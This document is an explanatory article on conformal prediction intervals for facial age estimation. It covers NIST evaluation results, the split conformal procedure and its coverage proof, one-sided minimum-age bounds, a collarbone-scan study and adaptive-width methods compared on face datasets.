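# Conformal prediction intervals for facial age estimation and their coverage limits

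## Age estimates from faces and the legal age check

Facial age estimation software predicts a person's age from a picture of their face. Websites and shops use it to check whether customers are old enough for adult content or alcohol. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that widens the single predicted age into a range and attaches a probability, called coverage, to that range. To interpret a result such as "19 to 27, 90% coverage", a reader needs to know what the system's operator is promising and about whom.

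If the operator has set the system up correctly, 90% coverage means that about nine in ten of all the people who go through the check will get a range that contains their real age. The rate for 17-year-olds, whom an age limit of 18 is meant to stop, could be higher or lower.

### What the software takes in and puts out

An age estimator receives the pixels of a photograph and returns a number. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests such software, specifies which functions developers must supply and which are optional. *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025) gives an example of the basic function in which a single picture goes in and "36.4" comes out. Some products return whole years only. One optional function returns a score for a narrower question, such as whether the person is over 25. Another also takes an earlier photograph of the same person at a known age, which improves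 accuracy. With it, the error of one algorithm from the French company Idemia fell from 3.02 to 1.99 years. A website has no such photograph of a new customer.

Developers train age estimators on photographs of people whose ages they know. To estimate someone's age, an estimator needs one photograph, which the operator can delete afterwards. Face recognition instead compares two photographs to decide whether they show the same person.

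Checking age from a face involves three different ages. True age is calculated from the date of birth and is the age that matters legally. Apparent age is how old a person looks to human viewers, and researchers usually measure it by averaging several people's guesses. Estimated age is the model's output. A boy of 17 may look 20 to a bartender and get an estimate of 22.3 from the software. If a developer calibrates intervals on viewers' guesses, the intervals will contain those guesses at the advertised rate but may not contain true age at that rate.

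Age estimates also vary between pictures of the same person. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, ran six algorithms on 1,991 of the self-portraits that the artist Noah Kalina has taken daily in the same pose since 2000. The estimates changed by 1.6 to 2.9 years on average from one day's picture to the next, depending on the algorithm. All six algorithms also overestimated his age, typically by about five years and often across the whole period. The researchers could not say why. They thought a wrong birth date unlikely and the pictures were good, so either something in his looks raises the estimates or the algorithms react to something outside the face. Averaging the estimates from several pictures would reduce the daily variation but not the five-year overestimate.

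### The size and direction of an error

Signed error is estimated age minus true age. It is positive when the model takes a person for older than they are. Mean absolute error drops the signs and averages what remains. For N people with true ages a and estimated ages â:

MAE = (1/N) × Σ |â − a|

If a model's signed errors for ten people are +0.4, −0.9, +1.1, +1.6, −2.0, +2.3, +2.9, −3.5, +4.0 and +7.3 years, its mean absolute error is 2.6 years. The mean signed error is +1.3 years, so the model overestimates this group's ages on average. A quantile of the absolute errors is the size that only a given share of people's errors exceed. The 90% quantile here is 4.0 years, since nine of the ten errors are no larger than that. Conformal prediction uses quantiles because a range that should hold for nine of these ten people has to be wide enough for every error except the largest, and the average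 doesn't show how wide that is.

NIST's results on visa photographs show why both mean signed error and mean absolute error are necessary. The algorithm neurotechnology-000 (NIST's labels join the developer's name to a version number) had a mean signed error of −0.19 years but a mean absolute error of 4.54 years, because large overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. The algorithm incode-000 had a smaller mean absolute error, 3.08 years, but overestimated age by 1.48 years on average. Hanaoka and colleagues warn that mean absolute error is the wrong measure for an age check, since it does not count how many estimates are far too high.

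Suppose the legal age is 18 and a model estimates that two customers are both 20. One is 23, so the signed error is −3, and the other is 17, so the signed error is +3. Mean absolute error treats these mistakes as equal, but letting the second customer through is a false acceptance, in which a person under the legal age passes as old enough. Biometric Update's *Beyond accuracy* makes the same point about a 17-year-old, whom a model may place at 20 or at 14 with the same three-year error but very different consequences.

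The operator doesn't know a customer's true age but may know how far off the estimates tend to be for similar pictures. If the first customer faced the camera in good light, and errors on such pictures rarely exceed a year and a half, an estimate of 20 is enough to let them in. If the second customer appears in a dim, tilted webcam frame, where errors of four years are ordinary, they could be 16 with the same estimate, so they should show a document.

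### NIST's running evaluation

Most public accuracy figures come from NIST's Face Analysis Technology Evaluation. Developers submit compiled software, and NIST runs it on photographs that the developers never see. The photographs, about 11.5 million in all, come from four government collections. NIST published its first study in 2014 and opened the current evaluation in September 2023. The evaluation is open indefinitely, and each developer can submit new software at most once every four months, so the rankings keep changing.

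| Collection | Photographs | People | Ages | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | 6,249,294 | 5,738,091 | 0–99 | US consular offices in Mexico; some are photographs of paper prints; 252×300 pixels |
| Mugshot | 1,482,667 | 1,482,667 | 18–99 | US police bookings with standard equipment; many at 480×600 pixels; year of birth only |
| Application | 1,054,704 | 802,332 | 14–98 | Interviews in US immigration offices; frontal pose, uniform background, no glasses; 300×300 pixels |
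| Border | 2,715,230 | 632,520 | 14–91 | Webcam that an officer points at a traveller; turned heads, bright backgrounds; 240×300 pixels |

None of these is a collection of phone selfies. In a selfie check the customer holds the camera, sees the result on the screen and can often try again. NIST's tests exclude such interactive sessions, as well as disguises and make-up meant to fool the software. The eyes are 69 pixels apart on average in the visa photographs and 38 in the border photographs. In typical live checks they are about 150 pixels apart, according to a white paper by the British age-check company Yoti, cited in Biometric Update's *NIST age estimation results show why rankings change by use case*. More pixels should make the estimates more accurate, while bedroom lighting and odd angles should make them less accurate. NIST measures the effect of resolution, but on booking photographs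 of white men aged 18 to 30.

A single algorithm's error can vary widely with the type of photograph. In the August 2025 edition of NIST's report, Hanaoka and colleagues report that yoti-003 had a mean absolute error of 2.4 years on mugshots, 3.3 on application photographs and 4.3 on border photographs for people aged 18 to 24. Part of that gap may reflect who is in each collection, but not all of it, because the algorithms perform worse on border photographs than on office photographs of the same people. To know the error on selfies, an operator therefore has to test the algorithm on selfies.

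The outlet Biometric Update analysed NIST's results after the update of 6 November 2026. On the visa collection, it put the lowest overall error at 2.3 years, for roc-003 from the US developer ROC, and the lowest error for ages 13 to 17 at 1.45 years, for innovatrics-004. The August 2025 edition of NIST's report predates both algorithms and so cannot confirm these figures, but they fit the trend in it. On the same photographs, the best overall error fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 in May 2024.

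Even roc-003, which has the best overall result, put only 71% of its estimates within three years of the true age. Its average error also depends on how the ages are weighted. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, reports 2.32 years when each age is weighted by its number of photographs, as Biometric Update does, and 3.26 years when every age counts equally, so the ages with fewer photographs are harder to estimate. The average error of 1.45 years for teenagers is small, but overestimating by one month is enough to classify a girl one month short of 18 as an adult.

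### From a number to an interval

A single estimate of 20 does not show how far off it might be. An interval expresses that uncertainty in years, so the operator can compare both ends with the legal age. If the legal age is 18, the operator can accept a customer whose interval is entirely above it, such as 19 to 27, and refuse one whose interval is entirely below it, such as 12 to 16. An interval of 16 to 23 includes ages on both sides of the limit, so the operator refers the customer to a second check, such as an identity document.

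Some schemes use only two of the three outcomes. Under the Challenge-T rule that NIST studies, the operator accepts anyone whose estimated age is at least T and refers everyone else. T is often 25 for a legal age of 18.

The width of the intervals matters as much as how often they contain the true age. A system that reported "0 to 110" for every face would almost always be right, but every customer would still have to show a passport. The intervals should be as narrow as possible while still containing the true age as often as the operator claims.

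### Coverage and exchangeability

Coverage is the probability that the interval contains the true age. If a shop checks 200 customers with a system that has 90% coverage, it should expect about 180 of the intervals to contain the customer's true age and about 20 to miss, though the count will vary by chance. The 20 misses may be spread evenly over the customers or fall mostly on teenagers, and the total is the same either way. Statisticians call this overall figure marginal coverage. It is an average over everyone who goes through the check and over the random choice of calibration set, the people of known age whom the developer kept out of training and used to compute the width of the interval.

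Applying results from the calibration set to a new customer assumes exchangeability, which means that the joint probability of the calibration people and the new customer is the same in any order. Under this assumption, the new customer's error is not likely to be larger or smaller than anyone else's just because they came after the calibration set.

If nine calibration faces and one customer's face are exchangeable, each of the ten is equally likely to have the largest estimation error (ties aside), so the customer's error has a one in ten chance of being the largest. This is true however accurate the estimator is and however its errors are distributed. But if the nine calibration photos come from a consular office and the customer's is a selfie taken in a dark bedroom, there is no longer any reason to expect that probability.

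The shuffle can also fail, less obviously, when one person supplies several pictures. Many travellers do so in NIST's border collection, which averages more than four photographs per person. Kalina's self-portraits suggest that pictures of one face can have similar errors. If nine pictures show one traveller and a tenth shows a stranger, the chance that the stranger's picture has the largest error is then closer to one in two, because the test compares little more than two people.

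## Split conformal intervals around an age estimate

Split conformal prediction adds intervals to an age estimator without changing the estimator. It is called "split" because the developer divides the data into one part for training and one for calibration. After training, the developer runs the estimator on the calibration set, picks one of the resulting errors as a margin, and puts that margin on both sides of every new estimate.

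Full conformal prediction uses everyone's data for both training and calibration. This makes better use of the data, but the developer has to retrain the model for every age the new customer might be. In the split version, the developer trains the model only once, on fewer people. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) explain in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that practitioners more often choose the split version because it avoids the repeated training.

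### The procedure

The developer first chooses α, the share of misses they are willing to accept. For 90% coverage, α is 0.10. The remaining steps are:

1. Train the estimator on one set of people.
2. Run it on n other people, the calibration set, and compute a score for each: s = |true age − estimated age|.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Call this score q.
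4. For a new customer with estimated age â, report the interval from â − q to â + q.

A score measures how badly a candidate age fits the model's output, and the interval contains every age whose score is at most q. The simplest score is the absolute error, which gives every customer an interval of the same width, whether their photograph is sharp or blurred. Other scores give widths that vary by face.

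Suppose a developer has 19 calibration faces, and the signed errors in years are −4.8, −3.3, −2.4, −1.7, −1.1, −0.7, −0.3, +0.2, +0.5, +0.9, +1.2, +1.5, +1.9, +2.2, +2.6, +2.9, +3.6, +4.1 and +6.5. The scores are the absolute values of these errors, and the three largest are 4.1, 4.8 and 6.5. For α = 0.10 the position is (19+1) × 0.90 = 18, so q is the 18th smallest score, 4.8 years. A customer with an estimated age of 24.0 gets the interval 19.2 to 28.8. A customer with an estimated age of 21.0 gets 16.2 to 25.8, which includes ages on both sides of 18.

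The "+1" in the formula accounts for the new customer, whose error is ranked along with the calibration errors. Leaving it out matters most in small calibration sets. In the earlier example with ten people, the 90% quantile of the absolute errors was 4.0 years. Using that as the margin gives only 82% coverage, because the customer is an eleventh person and the chance that their error is among the nine smallest of eleven is 9/11. The formula gives ⌈11 × 0.90⌉ = 10, so the developer has to use the tenth-smallest error, which is the largest, 7.3 years. This yields coverage of 10/11, or 91%.

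With eight calibration faces, the formula selects the ninth smallest score, which does not exist, so only an infinitely wide interval would guarantee the target coverage. A developer therefore needs at least 9 calibration faces for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%.

### Why the coverage holds

Kuchibhotla (2020), in *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests*, derives the coverage guarantee from the fact that each number in an exchangeable set is equally likely to take any position when the set is sorted.

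The developer finished the model before using the calibration set, so the same fixed rule produces the scores of the n calibration people and the new customer. If these n+1 people are exchangeable, their scores are too. Let R be the rank of the customer's score among all n+1 scores. If there are no ties, R is equally likely to be any integer from 1 to n+1.

Now write k for ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, so that q is the k-th smallest calibration score. The interval contains the customer's true age exactly when the customer's score is no larger than q. In that case fewer than k calibration scores lie below it, so R is at most k. If the customer's score is larger than q, at least k calibration scores lie below it, and R is at least k+1. Coverage is therefore the probability that R is at most k:

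coverage = k/(n+1)

Rounding up adds less than 1 to (n+1)(1−α), and dividing by n+1 gives both bounds:

1−α ≤ coverage ≤ 1−α + 1/(n+1)

With 19 faces and α = 0.10, coverage is 18/20, exactly 90%. With 1,000 faces it is 901/1,001, or 90.01%. The upper bound is useful because it rules out meeting the guarantee by making the intervals far wider than 90% coverage requires.

Tied scores are common when ages or estimates are in whole years. The lower bound on coverage still holds with ties, but coverage can exceed the upper bound. In an extreme case, if the model is wrong by exactly two years for everybody, q is two years and every interval contains the true age. Kuchibhotla restores the upper bound by adding a tiny random number to each score, which breaks the ties.

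Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds even for a model that fits the data extremely badly. A program that returned "30" for every face would still get intervals with 90% coverage, although they would need to be wide enough to contain the ages of nine in ten customers. The errors also don't have to follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). They can be lopsided or include a few enormous mistakes, because the proof uses only the order of the scores.

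The proof depends on exchangeability. The developer must also keep the people in the calibration set out of training. A model often fits its training faces more closely than new ones, so errors measured on the training faces are too small, which makes q too small. The same problem arises, usually to a lesser degree, when a developer tries several models on the calibration set and keeps the one with the smallest errors there.

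### A lower bound on age

A shop that sells alcohol needs to know whether a customer is at least 18 and has no use for the upper end of the interval. It can use a one-sided version, in which the score is the signed error. Kuchibhotla's theorem allows this, since it covers any score that the developer fixes using the training data alone. The candidate ages to keep are again those with a score of at most q:

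estimated age − true age ≤ q, which means true age ≥ estimated age − q

The lower bound is the estimated age minus q, and at least 90% of people are as old as their bound or older. In the example with 19 faces, the 18th smallest signed error is +4.1, so the customer with an estimate of 24.0 gets a lower bound of 19.9 years, compared with 19.2 for the two-sided interval. The bound is higher because the 4.8-year underestimate that set the two-sided margin does not raise the one-sided margin. An operator could accept everyone whose lower bound is at least 18.

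For a 95% lower bound, q is the 19th smallest signed error, +6.5. The same customer's bound drops to 17.5, so they now need a document, although they passed at the lower confidence level. If a model underestimates nearly everyone's age, q can be negative, which puts the lower bound above the estimate.

The lower end of a two-sided 90% interval is guaranteed to be only a 90% lower bound on a person's age. It would be a 95% bound if the 10% of misses divided evenly, with 5% of people younger than their interval and 5% older, but the two-sided guarantee covers only the total. The absolute error treats overestimates and underestimates alike, so all the misses could be people younger than their interval.

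Suppose a model's signed errors follow a bell curve with a mean of +1.5 years and a standard deviation of 3 years, which makes the mean absolute error about 2.7 years. The two-sided 90% margin is then about 5.5 years. About 9% of customers are younger than the lower end of their interval, and about 1% are older than the upper end. A bias of this size is realistic, since NIST measured almost the same bias for incode-000 on visa photographs.

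An operator who wants at most 5% of customers to be younger than their lower bound can calibrate the one-sided version with α = 0.05. In this example, the margin becomes about 6.4 years. An operator who also needs an upper bound can calibrate one separately at 95% and combine the two. Each bound then misses at most 5% of people, and the interval misses at most 10%.

### Coverage for one particular calibration set

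Marginal coverage is an average over calibration sets, but a developer usually draws only one set and uses the resulting q for every customer until the next update. If that set happens to contain faces whose ages are unusually easy to estimate, q is too small for all of those customers.

For a given q, coverage is the share of the population whose score is at most q. Angelopoulos and colleagues derive how coverage varies, assuming that the calibration people are drawn independently from the same population as the customers, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability. If the scores have no ties, the shares of the population scoring at or below each of the n calibration scores behave like independent, uniform draws between 0 and 1. Coverage is the k-th smallest of these shares, so it follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n+1−k. Its mean is k/(n+1), which agrees with the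 proof above, and its variance is approximately α(1−α)/(n+2).

For α = 0.10, the distribution gives these ranges:

| Calibration faces | Position of q | Range of coverage for 95% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18th | 74% to 99% |
| 100 | 91st | 84% to 95% |
| 1,000 | 901st | 88% to 92% |
| 10,000 | 9,001st | 89.4% to 90.6% |

With 19 calibration faces, the 90% guarantee holds on average, but the coverage of the system a particular shop has bought could be quite different. About one calibration set in twelve would give coverage below 80%. With 1,000 faces, the shop can expect coverage within two percentage points of 90%. Using ten times as many faces reduces the variation to about a third.

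A developer who wants more assurance can choose a slightly larger q. With 1,000 calibration faces, setting q to roughly the 916th smallest score instead of the 901st keeps coverage at 90% or higher for 95% of calibration sets. Full conformal prediction has no such guarantee in general. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score, which they describe as highly degenerate, for which full conformal coverage drops to zero in roughly a share α of training sets.

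### Minimum ages from collarbone scans

Forensic examiners estimate age from bones and teeth when young people, including some asylum seekers, have no reliable documents. The collarbone is useful around age 18 because it is the last bone to finish hardening. European protocols call for a minimum age, and in March 2026 a Spanish research group proposed using the lower end of a conformal interval as that minimum.

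Venema, De Luca and colleagues (2026), in *A practical artificial intelligence framework for legal age estimation*, used 1,158 CT scans of people who had died between the ages of 14 and 25. They trained a neural network on 742 scans, computed the interval margins on 184 and tested the result on the remaining 232, where the mean absolute error was 1.55 years. The test set included 38 minors, and the table shows for how many of them the interval's lower end was above 18. The counts of minors are calculated from the rates in the study.

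| Coverage level | Margin in years | Minors with a lower end above 18 | Adults with a lower end above 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate alone | 0 | 28 of 38 | 96% |
| 60% | 1.44 | 7 of 38 | 82% |
| 80% | 2.09 | 3 of 38 | 72% |
| 90% | 2.97 | 1 of 38 | 62% |
| 95% | 3.72 | 0 of 38 | 52% |
| 99% | 5.60 | 0 of 38 | 15% |

The estimate alone would have classed 28 of the 38 minors as adults, despite a mean error of a year and a half. The margin prevents nearly all of these mistakes, but at the 90% level more than a third of the adults cannot show from the scan that they are over 18. The choice of level can decide an individual case. Someone with an estimated age of 20.5 has a minimum age of 18.4 at the 80% level but 16.8 at the 95% level.

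The margins may not deliver the stated coverage, because Venema and colleagues take the largest of the smallest 90% of errors, without the "+1". With 184 scans, this shifts q by only one or two positions in the sorted errors, which hardly matters at 90%, but at 99% the correct margin would have been the largest error.

The larger problem is that they also used the 184 scans to choose the network's design and decide when to stop training. The mean error was 1.34 years on those scans and 1.55 years on the test scans, so the margins are probably too narrow for new people. The study's results table gives classification rates like those above but not the share of test intervals that contain the true age, which would have shown the size of the shortfall.

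The interval is also two-sided, so the 90% level would allow up to 10% of people to be younger than the lower end of their interval. Since the model tends to overestimate younger people's ages, these misses are likely to involve minors. One minor in 38 is encouraging, but with so few minors it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, and even the zero at the 95% level is compatible with a rate of about 9%.

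Combining several examinations raises the risk further. Under the European protocols, an examiner who has assessed several bones or teeth uses the highest minimum age. If the hand, the teeth and the collarbone each give a lower bound that is too high for 5% of people, the highest of the three could be too high for as many as 15%.

Venema and colleagues say that the method still needs testing on scans of living people. It is already being added to Skeleton-ID, a commercial forensic program from the company Panacea. Two of the researchers report ties to Panacea, including board membership.

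### Valid intervals 37 years wide

In *FlowSDR* (June 2026), Dong, Mcalinn and colleagues applied conformal prediction to face photographs. They used age as an example to test a general statistical method for condensing many measurements into a few. Their data were 23,705 images from UTKFace, a public collection that records each person's age in the image's filename.

The researchers shrank each image to 64×64 pixels and described it by 1,812 numbers, which record the directions of edges in small patches and the distribution of colours. They trained FlowSDR on these numbers rather than training a neural network on the images themselves. FlowSDR condenses the 1,812 numbers into four and uses those to estimate the probability of each age. The researchers used 70% of the images for training, 10% for model selection, 10% for calibration and 10% for testing.

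The model first outputs a range that should contain the true age with 95% probability. The score in this study is the number of years by which the true age falls outside that range, or zero if it falls inside, rather than the plain absolute error. Extending both ends of the range by q corrects it if it was too narrow.

The intervals contained the recorded age for 94.5% of the test images, against a target of 95%. Calibration and testing each used about 2,370 images, and with sets of that size, a difference of half a percentage point is well within chance. The intervals were 37.19 years wide on average. A simpler model, which assumes that ages follow a bell curve around each estimate, produced intervals that contained the recorded age for 93.8% of the images and were 42.53 years wide on average.

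An interval of 37 years could run from 6 to 43, which is too wide to distinguish a primary school child from the child's parents. If the interval is centred on the estimate, its lower end reaches 18 only when the estimated age is about 36.6 or more. A shop that relied on it would have to ask most customers in their twenties and early thirties for proof of age, even if the model estimated their ages perfectly.

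The intervals are still close to statistically valid, because they contain the recorded age about as often as intended. The intervals are wide because the model's errors are large. In the study's main comparison, which split the data slightly differently, FlowSDR's mean absolute error was about 7.6 years. Predicting the average age for everyone would have given an error of 15.4 years, so the edges and colours do contain information about age, but far too little for an age check.

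The 95% collarbone intervals are only 7.4 years wide, partly because everyone in that study was between 14 and 25, which limits how wrong an estimate is likely to be. A vendor could truthfully advertise "95% coverage" for a system as imprecise as the one built on UTKFace, so a buyer should also ask how wide the intervals are for customers near the legal age.

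## Intervals whose width depends on the face

When the score is the plain absolute error, a boy of 12 and a woman of 60 get the same margin, although age estimators usually make larger errors on older people. For example, *GATE*, a 2026 estimator, had a mean absolute error of 2.1 years for people aged 10 to 19 and 2.0 for people in their twenties, but 3.5 for people in their forties and 3.7 for people of 60 or over. Its developers measured these errors on CLAP2015, a collection labelled with apparent ages.

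Age is also harder to estimate from some faces than from others of the same age. GATE predicts a standard deviation along with each age, and for two 24-year-olds in the MORPH II collection it predicted standard deviations of 5.2 and 9.4 years. The developers attribute hard cases to unusually youthful or aged features, turned heads, harsh light, broad smiles, heavy make-up, beards and blur.

Suppose half of a website's visitors are children, whose ages a model misses by 1.2 years on average, and half are around 60, with an average error of 4.0 years. If the errors in both groups follow bell curves centred on zero, a constant margin of 6.4 years gives 90% coverage overall. Nearly all of the children's intervals contain the true age, but only 80% of the older people's do. The children's intervals are almost 13 years wide, when 5 years would be enough for 90% coverage.

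### Dividing by the expected error

A developer can train a second model to predict how large the error will be on a given face, and use that prediction to scale the score:

score = |true age − estimated age| / expected error

interval = estimated age ± q × expected error

Statisticians call this a normalised score. The developer picks q from the sorted calibration scores as before, but q is now a multiple of the expected error instead of a number of years. In the example, q would be about 2.06, which makes the margin 2.5 years for the children and 8.2 years for the older people. Coverage is 90% in both groups. The rank proof still applies, because the developer fits both models on the training set alone.

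Romano, Patterson and Candès describe two weaknesses of normalised scores in *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019). If errors are equally variable for all faces, the second model only adds noise, and the intervals are wider than with a constant margin. The other weakness matters more for neural networks. The second model learns from errors on the training faces, and a network that has nearly memorised those faces might be wrong by a tenth of a year on both children and 60-year-olds. The second model then predicts the same small error for everyone. Calibration makes q large enough to restore 90% coverage, but all the intervals have the same width again.

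### Predicting both ends of the interval

Romano and colleagues propose an alternative, conformalized quantile regression, which directly predicts the two ends of an age range instead of a single age. For a 90% interval, these are usually the 5% and 95% quantiles of age for people with similar faces, meaning the ages below which 5% and 95% of those people fall.

To train a model to predict a quantile τ, the developer replaces the usual squared error with the pinball loss:

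loss = τ × (true age − prediction), if the true age is above the prediction

loss = (1 − τ) × (prediction − true age), otherwise

For τ = 0.05, the loss is 0.95 for a prediction one year too high and 0.05 for a prediction one year too low. Suppose a share p of people with similar faces are younger than the prediction. Raising the prediction slightly increases the loss by 0.95 per year for each of them and reduces it by 0.05 per year for each of the others. The two effects balance when 0.95p = 0.05(1 − p), which gives p = 0.05, so the loss is smallest at the 5% quantile.

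The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Train a lower and an upper quantile model on the training set. One neural network with two outputs can do both jobs.
2. For each calibration face, compute the score max(lower − true age, true age − upper).
3. Sort the scores and pick one by the same rule as for a constant margin. Call it Q.
4. For a new customer, report the interval from lower − Q to upper + Q.

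The score is positive if the true age is outside the predicted range and negative if it is inside. Its size is the distance in years to the nearest end, as these four invented calibration faces show:

| Lower | Upper | True age | Lower − true age | True age − upper | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 21 | 17 | −2 | −4 | −2 |
| 52 | 68 | 60 | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| 19 | 27 | 28 | −9 | +1 | +1 |
| 22 | 31 | 20.5 | +1.5 | −10.5 | +1.5 |

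With 19 calibration faces and α = 0.10, Q is the 18th smallest score. If Q is +1.2, the predicted ranges were too narrow, and a range of 15 to 21 becomes 13.8 to 22.2. If Q is −0.8, 18 of the 19 true ages were at least 0.8 years inside their ranges. The ranges were therefore wider than necessary, and the correction moves each end inward by 0.8 years. A customer with a predicted range of 17.5 to 25 then gets an interval of 18.3 to 24.2. Where the legal age is 18, this customer is now accepted instead of referred.

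A negative Q can also leave an empty interval. With Q = −0.8, a predicted range of 20 to 21.5 would have a lower bound of 20.8 and an upper bound of 20.7. An empty interval counts as a miss under the coverage guarantee, and the operator should refer the customer to a second check.

The calibration step is necessary because quantile models alone often miss their target coverage. On 11 benchmark data sets, none containing faces, Romano and colleagues found that uncorrected quantile networks averaged 88.5% coverage against a target of 90%. They also cite another group's experiments in which coverage ranged from the 95% target to well below 50%, depending on the training settings. Li and Zhou (2024), in *Conformal Depression Prediction*, describe the same overconfidence in networks that score depression from videos of faces.

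With the correction, coverage averaged 90.05% across the 11 data sets. The intervals averaged 1.40 in length, compared with 1.81 for normalised scores and 2.16 for a constant margin, all using neural networks. These lengths are in rescaled units, not years, so that the data sets can be compared.

The lower model occasionally predicts a higher age than the upper model. Romano and colleagues found this to be rare for quantiles as far apart as 5% and 95%, and *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Efficiency in Conformalized Regression* (2025) proves that, for linear models, it becomes unlikely with enough training data. Sesia and Candès (2019), in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, swap the two predictions when this happens.

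Q adds the same number of years to a child's range as to a 60-year-old's. Sesia and Candès also tested a correction proportional to the range's width. A correction of 10% would extend the range 15 to 21 by 0.6 years at each end and the range 52 to 68 by 1.6 years. On all 12 of their data sets, the constant correction gave narrower intervals on average, usually by a few per cent, although the proportional one looks better suited to age. They recommend using 70 to 90% of the data for training and the rest for calibration. With less training data, the quantile models are too crude for the widths to vary usefully.

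### Calibrating each end separately

As with a constant margin, the two-sided guarantee limits only the total share of misses. If the target is 90% coverage, and 8% of people are younger than the lower prediction and 2% are older than the upper one, Q is about zero, and the lower end stays too high for 8% of people.

Romano and colleagues therefore give a variant that calibrates each end separately at 95%, like a pair of one-sided bounds. The score is lower − true age for the lower end and true age − upper for the upper end. In the example, both ends move down, the upper one because it was higher than necessary. On the benchmark data, the separate corrections made the neural networks' intervals 13% longer, 1.58 instead of 1.40.

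A legal check needs this variant whenever it uses one end of the interval as a limit on someone's age, as Venema and colleagues did with collarbone scans. A shop that only accepts or refers customers can leave out the upper model, but an operator who also refuses people when the upper end of their interval is below 18 needs both models.

The method improves on a constant lower margin by adjusting the margin to each photograph. For two customers who both look about 22, the lower model might predict 19.6 from a sharp picture and 16.9 from a dim one. Subtracting a correction of 0.9 years gives lower bounds of 18.7 and 16.0, so only the first customer can pass without a document.

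### Using errors on similar faces

A developer who already has an ordinary age estimator may not want to train quantile models. *Split Localized Conformal Prediction* (Han, Tang and colleagues, 2022) instead uses how accurate the estimator was on similar training faces. It measures similarity using the numbers in the network's second-to-last layer, which summarise a picture before the network turns it into an age. Training faces with more similar numbers get more weight.

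For each new face, the method computes a weighted quantile of the signed errors on the training faces. Suppose the estimate is 24 and, after weighting, 95% of the training estimates are no more than 2.8 years too high. The provisional margin is then 2.8 years, and the provisional lower bound is 21.2. The developer has already computed a provisional margin in the same way for each calibration face and subtracted it from that face's signed error. The correction is the 95th percentile of these differences. If it is 1.1 years, the final lower bound is 20.1. The method calculates the upper bound in the same way, with its own margin and correction.

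This method has the usual marginal guarantee, because the correction comes from faces the developer kept out of both training and weighting. One trained estimator also works for any coverage level, whereas changing from 90% to 95% with quantile regression normally means training new models. But the provisional margins come from training errors, so, as with the normalised score, they can be too small if the network has memorised its training faces. The correction, which is the same for every face, then makes up most of the margin.

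### Models that output a distribution of ages

A model can also output a probability for every possible age. Guha, Natarajan and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction via Regression-as-Classification*, divide the range of possible answers into 50 bins and train a network to assign a probability to each. For ages from 0 to 98, the centres of the bins would be two years apart. The usual loss for classifiers would treat a prediction two years off the same as one 40 years off, so Guha and colleagues use a loss that grows with the distance between a bin and the true value. They add a term that favours spread-out probabilities, since the network would otherwise tend to put all the probability in one bin.

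The score is the probability the network assigned to the true age, interpolated between bins. With 19 calibration faces and a 90% target, the developer would use the second-smallest of these probabilities as a threshold and report every age whose probability is at least that high. The reported set has the same marginal guarantee as the other conformal methods, but it can have gaps. For a face with heavy makeup, the reported ages might be 15 to 17 and 21 to 24. An operator enforcing a legal age of 18 must use the lowest reported age, 15, and refer this customer.

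Treating ages as ordered categories can also make prediction sets smaller. In tests on UTKFace, *Provably Minimum-Length Conformal Prediction Sets for Ordinal Classification* (2025) reports sets about 40% smaller than those of the best existing method at 90% coverage, and about 25% smaller at 99% coverage.

GATE also outputs a distribution for each face, a bell curve with its own mean and standard deviation, but this distribution has no conformal guarantee by itself. An operator could report the mean plus or minus 1.645 standard deviations as a 90% interval, but this is correct only if the errors follow the predicted curves. The CLAP2015 results suggest they do not. For people in their twenties, the average predicted standard deviation was 5.25 years, which implies a mean absolute error of about 4.2 years, roughly twice the measured 2.0 years. Part of the gap may be because GATE's final estimate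 comes from similar training faces instead of the mean of the curve. A developer could still use the standard deviation as the expected error in a normalised score, and calibration would then correct its overall size.

Predicted distributions can also be too narrow. In *Generalized Neural Distributional Regression*, da Silva, Cancho and Suzuki (2026) trained a network on UTKFace to predict a bell curve cut off at age zero. Their 95% intervals also allow for uncertainty in the curve itself. They contained the true age for 97.2% of the 15,173 training faces but only about 89.4% of the 4,742 test faces, missing about twice as many as intended. The researchers attribute this partly to overfitting. Dong and colleagues, also using UTKFace, came within half a percentage point of 95% with much cruder image features because they calibrated their predicted distribution on separate faces.

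### Results on IMDB-WIKI

Han and colleagues compared several of these methods on photographs of faces, with a coverage target of 90%. They trained ResNet-34, a standard image network, to estimate age. They used 60% of the data for training, 20% for calibration and 20% for testing.

They list two collections, UTKFace and IMDB-WIKI, which contains more than 500,000 faces from the websites IMDb and Wikipedia. The main results do not name the collection, but it must be IMDB-WIKI, since they cover 93,627 faces and UTKFace has fewer than 24,000. The paper has no separate results for UTKFace. Each cell gives the average width in years and the coverage:

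| Method | All faces | Ages 0–20 | Ages 21–60 | Over 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localised score | 4.65 / 90.03% | 3.75 / 90.04% | 4.63 / 90.19% | 5.54 / 89.82% |
| CD-Split | 12.79 / 90.15% | 8.63 / 90.23% | 14.82 / 90.56% | 10.97 / 89.14% |
| Normalised score | 16.26 / 91.12% | 20.39 / 92.24% | 15.43 / 90.89% | 17.69 / 90.46% |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 23.14 / 91.24% | 23.95 / 91.37% | 22.98 / 91.19% | 23.47 / 91.25% |
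| LVD | 32.47 / 94.45% | 38.64 / 95.49% | 31.23 / 94.22% | 29.07 / 93.34% |

CD-Split estimates a distribution of ages for each face and calibrates separately within groups of faces that have similar distributions. LVD gives more weight to similar faces, as the localised score does, but its intervals were far too wide here.

Conformalized quantile regression did best on the benchmarks of Romano and colleagues, but here its intervals were 23 years wide and hardly varied between age bands. Han and colleagues blame the pinball loss, which they consider ineffective for training large networks. With the normalised score, the youngest people had the widest intervals, the reverse of what GATE's errors would suggest. Calibration still brought both methods to the target coverage, although the predicted widths were of little use.

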